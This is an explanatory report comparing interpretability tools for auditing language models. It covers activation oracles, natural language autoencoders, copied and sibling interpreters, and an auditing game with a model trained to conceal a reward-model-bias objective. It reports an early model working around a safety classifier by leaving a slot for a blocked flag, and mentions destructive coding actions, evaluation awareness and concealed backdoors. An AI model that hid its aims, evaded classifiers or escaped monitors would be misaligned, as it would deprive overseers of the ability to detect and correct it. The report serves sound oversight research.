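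Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these faults by changing the training. Their most effective change was a new set of questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split some of the subject's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the subject's activations on that part, which may already reflect where the reasoning is going. An oracle that only reconstructs the text should do badly on such questions.

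Bauer and colleagues also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, used the subject's own reasoning instead of web pages for the text-prediction task, and doubled the strength of the injection. On their benchmark, where guessing would score 0, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. But they call the gains in capability marginal and think the main benefit is that the oracles are easier to use. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched simple probes but never clearly beat them.

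Oracles built on Qwen models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, which matters a great deal when interpreting clean reports. On one task, the original oracle had to detect whether the subject was being sycophantic, or telling the user what they wanted to hear. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But given one sycophantic case and one honest case, it leaned further towards "yes" on the sycophantic one 83% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have collected many clean reports and missed this usable signal.

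Repeating a question can show which answers to trust. On the Taboo words, single answers in Bauer and colleagues' tests were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Such agreement makes a named secret much more credible. Without it, the auditor has learned very little and should not treat the lack of agreement as evidence that the model has no secret.

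### From questions to descriptions

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can answer themselves, and auditors can ask it only about dangers they have thought of. A question may also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of the version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied to an English prompt in Russian. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could say yes just because that sounds plausible. They also found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. One of those oracles, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

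A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs two copies of the subject model. One, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and the other, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The NLA receives no question, and its training needs no known answers because each description is judged by whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. A third copy of the subject stays frozen and supplies the activations.

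The verbalizer is a full copy of the subject. Tokens normally enter a model as lists of numbers called embeddings. The verbalizer always receives the same prompt, which contains one special token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer receives nothing else, not even the text that the subject was processing. It then writes four or five short passages, about 500 tokens in total.

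The reconstructor is a copy of the subject cut off after the layer that the activation came from. For the main Claude NLAs, that layer was two thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the final token. Processing a description leaves a model in a different state from processing the original text, so the reconstructor corrects for the difference by multiplying its activation by a learned matrix and adding a learned list of numbers.

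Untrained copies cannot do this, partly because the verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. To start the training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what came next. They also recorded the subject's activation at each cut, then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 was given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model would be processing, and any bias in them can carry over to the NLA.

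After this warm start, the two copies train together. Each round goes as follows:

1. Collect a batch of activations from the frozen copy as it processes ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer describe each activation, usually several times.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and measure how far off it is.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to bring its reconstructions closer to the originals.
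5. Adjust the verbalizer's weights to make the descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely.

The fourth step is ordinary regression. The fifth uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various outputs and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. The researchers need it because the verbalizer picks each word by random sampling, and they cannot directly calculate how a small change in its weights would alter the resulting distance. The verbalizer's reward rises as that distance shrinks.

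### What the reconstruction score measures

Both copies are working to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction‖²

The double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how much activations vary in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

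FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖activation − mean activation‖²

The denominator is the loss of a system that always returns the average activation. That system has an FVE of 0, and a system that reconstructs every activation perfectly has an FVE of 1.

A toy case with two numbers per activation shows how this works. The four activations below have a mean of (2, 4).

| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared distance from the reconstruction |
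|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 6) | 5 | (2, 5) | 2 |
| (3, 6) | 5 | (2, 5) | 2 |
| Average | 5 | | 1.5 |

The FVE is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7, which is about as high as real NLAs get. The warm start usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training added about the same amount.

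The last two activations in the table have the same reconstruction, as they would if the verbalizer had described them in the same words. The score is still 0.7, even though the descriptions have lost the whole difference between these two activations. A hidden aim could be lost in the same way. If it accounted for 1% of the variation in a model's activations, missing it completely would lower an NLA's FVE by only 0.01.

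The loss also doesn't measure whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a wedding" for every activation from text about contract law, and for nothing else, the reconstructor could learn the pairing. The false description would then earn as high a reward as a true one.

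The training also doesn't reward readable text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start trains the verbalizer to write ordinary English, and a penalty helps keep it doing so. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have moved from what they were after the warm start. With enough training, the two copies might still develop a private code, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one.

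There is still some reason to hope that the descriptions are true. The reconstructor starts as a language model, which already connects words with their usual meanings, so an accurate description is a convenient way to convey information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, and scores improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The descriptions also contained many false details throughout training, so a high FVE does not guarantee that any particular sentence is true.

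### The audit of a model with a hidden motivation

The most demanding test of NLAs so far is the auditing game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* introduced the game, in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and analysing the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA would help an AI agent do the same task, especially when the agent could not search the training data.

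The hidden motivation concerns reward models, which developers use during training to score a model's responses in place of human judges. In the first stage of making the variant, its training text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as a bias against advising users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the variant to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The variant had acquired something closer to an aim than a list of habits, since the original project found that it also showed behaviours it had never been rewarded for if it believed that reward models favoured them.

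Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the variant's own weights but trained it only on general text, without the invented documents. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on general text, at the same layer, just before the middle of the model. Earlier research had made them suspicious of successes with sparse autoencoders. In that work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the variant's own training data but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

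The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. It could talk to the variant and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder or a search of training data. It then had to submit a report naming the root cause of the variant's misbehaviour and the resulting habits it had found. To win, the agent had to go beyond identifying the chocolate habit and establish in its report that the variant had learned of its biases as a documented feature of reward models.

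Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a fixed rubric. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until its grades matched theirs. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought an earlier version undervalued it. The clause seems fair given the test's purpose, but it favours tools like the NLA and makes the win rates hard to compare with those of earlier studies.

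| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Result with an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% wins, even with other interpretability tools | 12% to 15% wins |
| First-stage text only, including the invented documents | Good, from search alone | No better |
| All the training data | Worse than with first-stage text only | Better than without an NLA |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably raise the win rate in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

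The agent did worse when it had more of the training data. When it had data from the later stage of training, it spent most of its time there, apparently because it expected misbehaviour to come from that stage. With only the first-stage text, it soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. An NLA was close to a distraction in that case. A real developer might not find the cause so easily, because the harmful examples could be very rare, or there might be no particular examples to find.

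In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The NLA helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, but it did not help the agent find significantly more odd habits.

The 12% to 15% win rate comes from repeated audits of one model with a secret. If the attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten of them would produce at least one win about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to tell a correct report from the wrong ones. Repeating the audit would not help if the NLA never described the model's secret, and attempts on a single variant cannot show how common models with that problem are.

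### Knowledge in the starting weights

Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the training drew out knowledge the variant already had. The verbalizer started with the weights of the variant, which had been trained on the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder doesn't start with those weights and learns its features from the activations in its training data. If that data is general text, it has few chances, if any, to learn a feature for a fictitious paper.

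This inheritance makes the NLA more useful but its descriptions harder to interpret. The activation may have contained the idea of the Oxford study, which the verbalizer then put into words. Or it may have contained only a vague hint about rewards, and the verbalizer filled in the rest from memory. The difference hardly matters in the game, where the question was whether the variant knew about the biases, because anything the copy remembers about the study came from the variant. But an auditor who wants to know whether the variant was thinking about reward models when it wrote a particular recipe has to tell the two explanations apart.

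A copied interpreter can also find secrets that were never in its weights, as the oracle did with the Taboo words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues obtained a similar result with NLAs built for four original models. They subtracted each original model's activations from those of its Taboo-trained versions and gave the NLA the difference. For most versions, some of the NLA's descriptions named the secret word. But the secrets were words like "moon" and "gold", which the original models had already learned, whereas no ordinary model has learned about the Oxford study. The subject's own weights are probably most useful when the secret involves something that the subject learned and its parent did not.

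An interpreter from a parent model may also work worst where the auditor most needs it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the FVE for Taboo-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tried. It was lower than for the original by 0.075 on neutral prompts and by 0.309 on prompts about the game, where the extra training had changed the model most. The original NLA was no longer usable for a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developer had retrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

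These results matter for the audits of Anthropic's own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the NLAs for their most capable models from a Claude model at an early stage of fine-tuning, before most of the reinforcement learning. They report that these NLAs transfer well to related versions, but say they have not studied this carefully. If a model acquired a new aim late in training, that aim would be missing from the weights its NLA started with. The NLA might still detect the aim from the activations, but the success with the Haiku variant is weaker evidence that it would, because that NLA started from a fully trained model.

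### Cost and coverage

Training an NLA takes far more compute than training an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the FVE for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 by training for a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to 576 chip-hours, excluding the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than twice as large, in about 90 chip-hours on the related H200. Their oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 chip-hours.

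Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for anything much longer. Production audits often involve longer transcripts. Anthropic also rules out NLAs for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Probes and sparse autoencoders take very little compute to run and could cover far more.

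Outside researchers face tighter limits. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a LessWrong post about auditing fine-tuned versions of Llama, chose tokens by how badly the NLA reconstructed them, because including every token was not feasible. On Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, anyone can use NLAs that Anthropic trained for two open models. By default, a user can make up to 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens in each, or at most 1,920 tokens an hour.

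Auditors therefore have to sample, and a sample can miss what they are looking for. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model openly expressed in its responses. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a small part of them openly expressed awareness. Even at tokens right next to such a remark, the NLA's descriptions did not mention awareness.

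Suppose a sign of a hidden aim appears at 20 tokens in a response of 5,000, and the NLA always describes it correctly. A random sample of 50 tokens would still miss all 20 about 82% of the time, so the resulting report would show no sign of the aim. Choosing tokens more cleverly could improve these odds, as could concentrating on places where signs tend to appear, such as the start of the assistant's turn in the Haiku variant. Both approaches require some idea of where the sign will be.

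The choice of layer also limits coverage, because each of these NLAs reads only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA for the Haiku variant just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from NLAs they trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might well have chosen the later layer, the usual one for Claude NLAs, and would have found the odd habits but not the motivation behind them.

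## Copies, siblings and independent interpreters compared

The copied interpreter that helped audit the Haiku variant had an advantage because its initial weights already contained the invented Oxford study. But those weights could also give a copy its subject's faults, so a developer who could use an unrelated model needs a good reason to choose a copy. The usual reason is that a model may have privileged access to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs.

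Barez and colleagues count the privileged access hypothesis among the core hypotheses of research on models' internal workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) state a testable version of it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*: a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If this is true, sharing weights makes an interpreter more accurate, and an auditor has to weigh that gain against the risk that the interpreter shares the model's faults.

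### Several explainers for one subject

Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several explainers on the same questions about one subject model. The questions came from three tasks whose answers the researchers could obtain without asking any explainer.

In the feature task, the explainer received a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, inserted in place of a token's embedding, and was asked what sort of text activates it. A judge model compared the answer with an existing label.

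The patching task uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different run. For example, while the subject processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers might swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes.

In the hint task, the subject gets a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what would happen to the subject's answer without the hint.

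On the patching and hint tasks, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the share of explanations that were exactly right.

| Task | Subject | Explainer made from the subject | Explainer made from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
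| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copies won every comparison, by 7 to 25 percentage points. On the feature task, Llama's copy scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70. Reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59.

The gap was much wider when the explainers had to describe whole activations, which are closer to what an auditor wants explained. The researchers scored these descriptions by having another model use each one to predict where in a text the pattern would be strong, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the pattern's actual strength. The correlation was 0.50 for Llama's copy and 0.21 for Qwen. Even an untrained copy of Llama reached 0.43, although this was the best of five settings.

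Copies also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the available training features, Llama's copy reached 71% of its final judge score, and Qwen reached 35%. This matters to developers because good labels are expensive to produce.

But sharing weights did not help much on the hint task without training. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on about two thirds of the test questions, yet the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. An auditor who asked it whether the hint affected its answers would have been wrongly told that it didn't on most of the questions where it did.

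### Similarity and identity

Related models sometimes explained a subject's features as well as its own copy did, or better. When the subject was Llama 3.1 8B, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, and a version trained to follow instructions both explained its features as well as its copy did. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the copy scored 43% on the feature task and the instruction-following sibling scored 57%. Li, Guo and colleagues think the sibling's extra abilities mattered more there than a perfect match between the models.

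Having activations similar to the subject's seems to help a model explain it. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and the other models on the same inputs and compared their activations at matching places. On one measure, similarity was 97% for Llama 3 8B, 85% for the instruction-following version and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. The models with more similar activations generally gave better explanations.

Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from the same family, did badly until the researchers dealt with a mismatch in activation size. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the 8B model's, so it needs a learned matrix, called a projection, to convert the ones it receives. The model scored 0.13 on whole activations when the projection started as random numbers. The score rose to 0.34 when the researchers trained the projection beforehand to make the smaller model's activations resemble the larger one's.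 Qwen did not get this preliminary training, so the study may overstate the disadvantage of using a model from another family.

Another of their experiments suggests that the copies were doing more than interpreting activations. In the patching task, the researchers also trained explainers without the inserted activation, so they had only the text and the location of the replacement. Qwen's copy still scored 59.9%, compared with 54.1% for a Llama explainer that had the activation. The copy therefore kept more than half of its lead without the activation, and the same was true when Llama was the subject. Much of the advantage presumably came from the copy's knowledge of how its subject responds to such prompts.

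### Predicting one's own behaviour

This distinction helps make sense of confusing results about whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two of them. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it was more accurate than a second model trained on data about the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models about their linguistic knowledge, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and found that a model's answers tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

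Song and colleagues also challenged Comsa and Shanahan's report that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model's answers in the follow-up depended on the style of the sentence, not on the actual setting. Anyone who could see the sentence could therefore have made the same guess.

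*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same two models as the patching and hint comparisons, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found no advantage for a model judging claims about itself. It trained each model to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions, many of them based on real conversations. One version of each model learned from claims about itself, and another from claims about the other model. Training improved the predictions considerably, but each model judged claims about the other just as well as the other judged claims about itself.

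By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a slight advantage, even over those from stronger models in other families. Some of this advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which an outside explainer did not see. But Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write such reasoning, had the advantage too.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model can predict its behaviour by simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the property that the question is about. A copy can do this well because it has the subject's weights. The hint task involves little besides simulation, since a copy that answers the question without the hint has found what it needs to predict. By contrast, another model can learn general conversational habits from examples. This difference may explain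 why the same pair of models showed a large advantage in one study and none in the other, although nobody has tested this directly.

If the advantage comes from simulation, it is of limited use to an auditor, who can usually put the subject in any situation they can describe well enough to ask about. Asking is quicker, but testing the subject directly is more reliable, and a subject that recognises tests may also recognise a hypothetical question as a test.

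The strongest evidence that a model can report something it was never told comes from Plunkett and colleagues. As Singh and colleagues describe it, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose things like flats, refrigerators and holidays for 100 invented people. Each person had five preferences with random strengths, which the training data never stated. The model's reports of these strengths had a correlation of 0.54 with the ones that drove its choices, and of 0.74 after training on examples of accurate reports. When the original GPT-4o was asked to guess the strengths, the correlation was 0.10.

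Even here, an outsider could have found the answer without asking the model. The researchers estimated the strengths by statistical analysis of the model's choices, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the numbers they had used in training. But the analysis needed many choices of the right kind, so an auditor who had not thought to examine choices about refrigerators might still learn something by asking the model.

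### What a description adds to the transcript

A copied interpreter has an activation to work from, unlike an outsider with only the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this makes a difference. They used two methods older than activation oracles and NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

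The researchers began with a standard benchmark of six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. The subject processed text that mentioned the country, and the interpreter had to name the currency from the subject's activations. The researchers also gave a copy of the model the same question and the original text, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only copy each answered 64% of questions correctly, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With a Mistral model, the text-only copy did better than either method.

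The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and had another model answer questions using the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most of the six kinds of fact. High scores on the benchmark therefore cannot show that an interpreter has found anything beyond the text.

A harder test used facts that only the subject had learned. The researchers trained the subject on biographies of fictional people and asked the interpreters about them. In the first version, a person's name hinted at the facts, as names often do with nationality. The second version shuffled the facts so that the names were misleading, and the third used invented names and facts. For country of origin, LIT's accuracy was 72% in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. In the second version, the interpreters' answers matched the original facts better than the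 shuffled ones the subject had learned, because the interpreters were mostly guessing from the names.

A more worrying error appeared in the reverse arrangement, where the interpreter had learned about the invented people and the subject had not. A faithful interpreter would have found nothing to report, yet LIT gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of this. But the higher figures suggest that the interpreter was attributing its own knowledge to the subject.

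Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when they had models predict labels derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

This is the dispute that matters most to an auditor, who has usually read the transcript already. The weight of an interpreter's report then depends on a likelihood ratio that takes the transcript into account:

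probability of the report, given the transcript and a true claim ÷ probability of the report, given the transcript and a false claim

If the interpreter derives its report entirely from the transcript, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1, however accurate the report is. This also applies to clean reports, because an interpreter working only from a harmless-looking transcript will report nothing wrong whether or not the subject has a hidden aim.

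The study used models with about eight billion parameters and mostly tested question answering, and newer methods have passed harder tests. For example, the activation oracle found secret Taboo words that it could not have read in the transcript, so activations can carry usable information that the text lacks. Still, the experiments by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues show that before citing an interpreter's report, a developer needs to rule out that the transcript alone was enough to produce it. Checking this takes little work. The developer can give the interpreter's question and the transcript to a model that has no access to the activations, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

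### Whether the advantage is introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that any advantage a copy has over an outsider in explaining its subject comes from how the models are built and is not evidence of introspection. A copy computes with the same kind of activations as its subject, while any other model first has to learn to translate them. The results on similarity support their argument, since a close sibling did as well as a copy, and a better projection closed much of the gap for a larger model.

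Singh and colleagues reserve the term "introspection" for cases where a model has an internal state that represents another of its states, beyond the ordinary processing that every layer carries out. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. The rule might detect tampering very reliably without any such self-monitoring.

An auditor has little reason to care about that distinction. People rely on a smoke alarm, which does not understand fire, because they know how often it goes off when there is smoke. An interpreter's report can likewise be good evidence if the interpreter has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, whatever mechanism produces the report.

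The mechanism does matter when an auditor has to extrapolate from the tests to a new kind of case. A rule that responds to large activations would miss tampering that left activations at their normal size. Singh and colleagues tested for this kind of limitation by extending Lindsey's concept injection experiments. Besides trials with and without an injected concept, they ran trials where the prompt pushed the concept instead of an injection, using lines such as "Everything is about" followed by the concept's name.

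When the only options were an injected thought or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in response to these prompts. When manipulation through the prompt was added as a third option, they still could not reliably tell it from injection. With one wording of the question, Llama attributed real injections to injection 40% of the time and to the prompt 38% of the time. It seems to have detected that something was unusual without reliably identifying the cause. Its reports could still give an auditor a useful lead, since the auditor can read the prompt and rule it out as the explanation, but it would be a mistake to rely on the model's account of the cause.

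### Siblings and earlier snapshots

Since close relatives can explain a model about as well as its own copy, a developer can train an interpreter before the final model exists. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic did this by training an earlier version of the model as the verbalizer, the half of an NLA that describes activations.

The subjects of these analyses were also early versions, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour they illustrate may not be fully representative of the final model. A safety case would therefore have to account for two differences, one between the interpreter and the version it described, and another between that version and the one people would use. For example, Anthropic used the verbalizer to study destructive actions during coding, and believes that these became much rarer and less severe in the final version. An interpreter's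 account of why an early version took such actions may help explain them, but only tests of the final version can show that they have become rare.

There is limited evidence on how large the first gap can become. Light fine-tuning did little harm to NLAs in tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs also appear to work on a model's pretrained version and on separate branches of its training. A developer could check how well the old interpreter reconstructs each new version's activations, although a good average could hide failures on the few activations that changed most.

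Some siblings work only from text. For instance, Anthropic has other Claude models grade transcripts. These graders can read far more text than a person could, but they have no access to activations, so they have the same access to the subject as an outsider. Being related to the subject therefore brings the risk of shared judgements without the benefit of similar activations.

### Models from other families, probes and sparse autoencoders

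An interpreter from another model family loses most of the advantage of similar activations, and sometimes does much worse. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Mistral's model to answer questions about Llama's activations, it got about 8% right on average across the six kinds of fact, compared with 64% for a Llama interpreter. Patchscopes did poorly in both arrangements. The difference was much smaller when Li, Guo and colleagues had Qwen describe Llama's features, so how much worse an independent interpreter does depends on the task and probably also on how well researchers align the two models.

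A weak independent interpreter can still be worth adding. Suppose a copy detects 60% of models with a hidden aim and misses 40%. A second copy that misses the same models adds nothing, so clean reports from both can multiply the odds of safety by at most 2.5. An outside interpreter that detects only 30% of these models, but whose misses are unrelated to the copy's, reduces the share that both miss to 28% and raises the limit to about 3.6. However, separate weights do not guarantee unrelated misses, because a hidden aim that leaves only faint traces in the activations will be hard for any interpreter to detect.

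Probes and sparse autoencoders are independent in a different way, because they are simple calculations with no knowledge of the world to draw on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect them to be less likely than an NLA to describe something the activation does not contain, although they may miss information the model stores in a more complicated form.

They cost less to run, so they are suitable for searching large numbers of transcripts. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked features associated with deception, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested and other concerns. It flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A pipeline based on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as fiction that involved the concept. Researchers reviewed the most concerning groups.

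The sparse autoencoder flagged transcripts independently of Claude's judgement, but Claude then filtered them. If Claude tended to excuse the same behaviour that the subject tended to engage in, it could remove the evidence before a human reviewer saw it. Auditors who use simple tools to avoid shared faults therefore need to check what happens to the output afterwards, for example by reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that Claude removed.

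Different interpreters can also give different impressions of the same episode. In one case from the system card, a safety classifier stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the flag later. As it wrote this plan, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. The verbalizer's descriptions were more sympathetic, and one included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call." The classifier blocked this attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

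Anthropic considers the two accounts compatible. It interprets the features as tracking the fact that the model was getting around a check, and the descriptions as showing that the model thought this was legitimate. That may be correct, but the evidence that the model thought so comes only from the sibling's descriptions. An auditor with only the sparse autoencoder would have had more reason for suspicion, while one with only the verbalizer might have stopped investigating.

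The table compares the main options. Independent interpreters have two rows because another language model and a simple mathematical tool tend to fail in different ways.

| Interpreter | Access to the subject | Shared training | Likely errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject itself | Can simulate its own answers; may be unable to report its activations | All | Convincing reasons unrelated to the real process; answers that depend on the wording | Very low |
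| A copy | Activations in a familiar form | All, plus training as an interpreter | Details invented or filled in from the text or from memory | High for NLAs, lower for oracles |
| A sibling | Nearly as good as a copy's if the models are close; text only when used as a grader | Most | The same as a copy's, plus missing what changed between versions | Lower per version if the developer reuses it |
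| A model from another family | Activations it must first learn to translate | Some, mainly public text | Failure to interpret the activation; its own knowledge attributed to the subject | Similar to a copy's, plus the work of alignment |
| A probe or sparse autoencoder | Activations directly | None, apart from learning from the subject's activations | Concepts it has no label or feature for | Low to run, but people or models must interpret the results |

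### Who runs the interpreter

An interpreter can be independent of the subject even if the people running it are not. A developer might use a rival's model to explain its own, but it would still choose which layer and tokens to examine, how strong a signal must be to count, and which results to publish. These choices can decide the outcome. For example, an auditor who had examined the wrong layer of the Haiku variant could have reported in good faith finding no sign of the hidden motivation.

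An outside organisation that makes these choices itself provides a check on the developer's choices, even if it uses the developer's interpreter. This does not protect against faults in the interpreter, since a copy that misses a hidden aim will miss it no matter who runs it. A safety case may need both kinds of independence, and evidence of one should not count as evidence of the other.

In the assessment of Mythos Preview, the behavioural tests were more independent of Anthropic than the interpretability work was. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and used their results in its overall risk assessment. The analyses of the model's internals in the system card are Anthropic's own.

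Outside findings can also reach readers through the developer. The system card summarises Eleos AI Research's assessment of the model's welfare, and the day after publication Anthropic corrected that summary to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it shows why it helps if outside assessors can publish their findings separately.

It is hard for an outside auditor to use a copy of the subject as an interpreter, because making one requires the subject's weights, which developers of the most capable models usually keep secret. Li, Guo and colleagues could train and compare so many explainers because the weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma are public. For a closed model, the developer must provide an interpreter or allow the auditor enough access to train one. Otherwise, the auditor can question the subject and analyse its choices, as Plunkett and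 colleagues did with GPT-4o, but cannot examine its activations.

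## Blind spots an interpreter can share with its subject

An interpreter that hides nothing can still have a blind spot, a kind of danger it misses however often the auditor repeats the audit. A blind spot does the most harm when the subject shares it. The subject's answers and the interpreter's output then both omit the danger, and the auditor counts two clean reports that have a single cause. An interpreter can acquire a blind spot from its subject's weights, from its training data, or from a related model that generated its training labels.

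### Information a model cannot put into words

A copied interpreter starts with its subject's weights, and so with its subject's ability to put things into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when researchers can detect it by analysing the model's internal mechanisms. A copy trained to describe activations might be unable to state it either, and they are uncertain whether an NLA would reveal a danger stored in this way. They call the concern speculative and say that it does not seem to have held back their audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that missed a danger for this reason would produce the same results as one where there was no danger to find.

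But a model's failure to answer a question does not prove that the information can't be put into words. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying bloggers' ages and the periods in which books were written from a copy's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, as it was with essay writers' native languages. The original model's activations contained the information, and a copy trained to describe them could put it into words.

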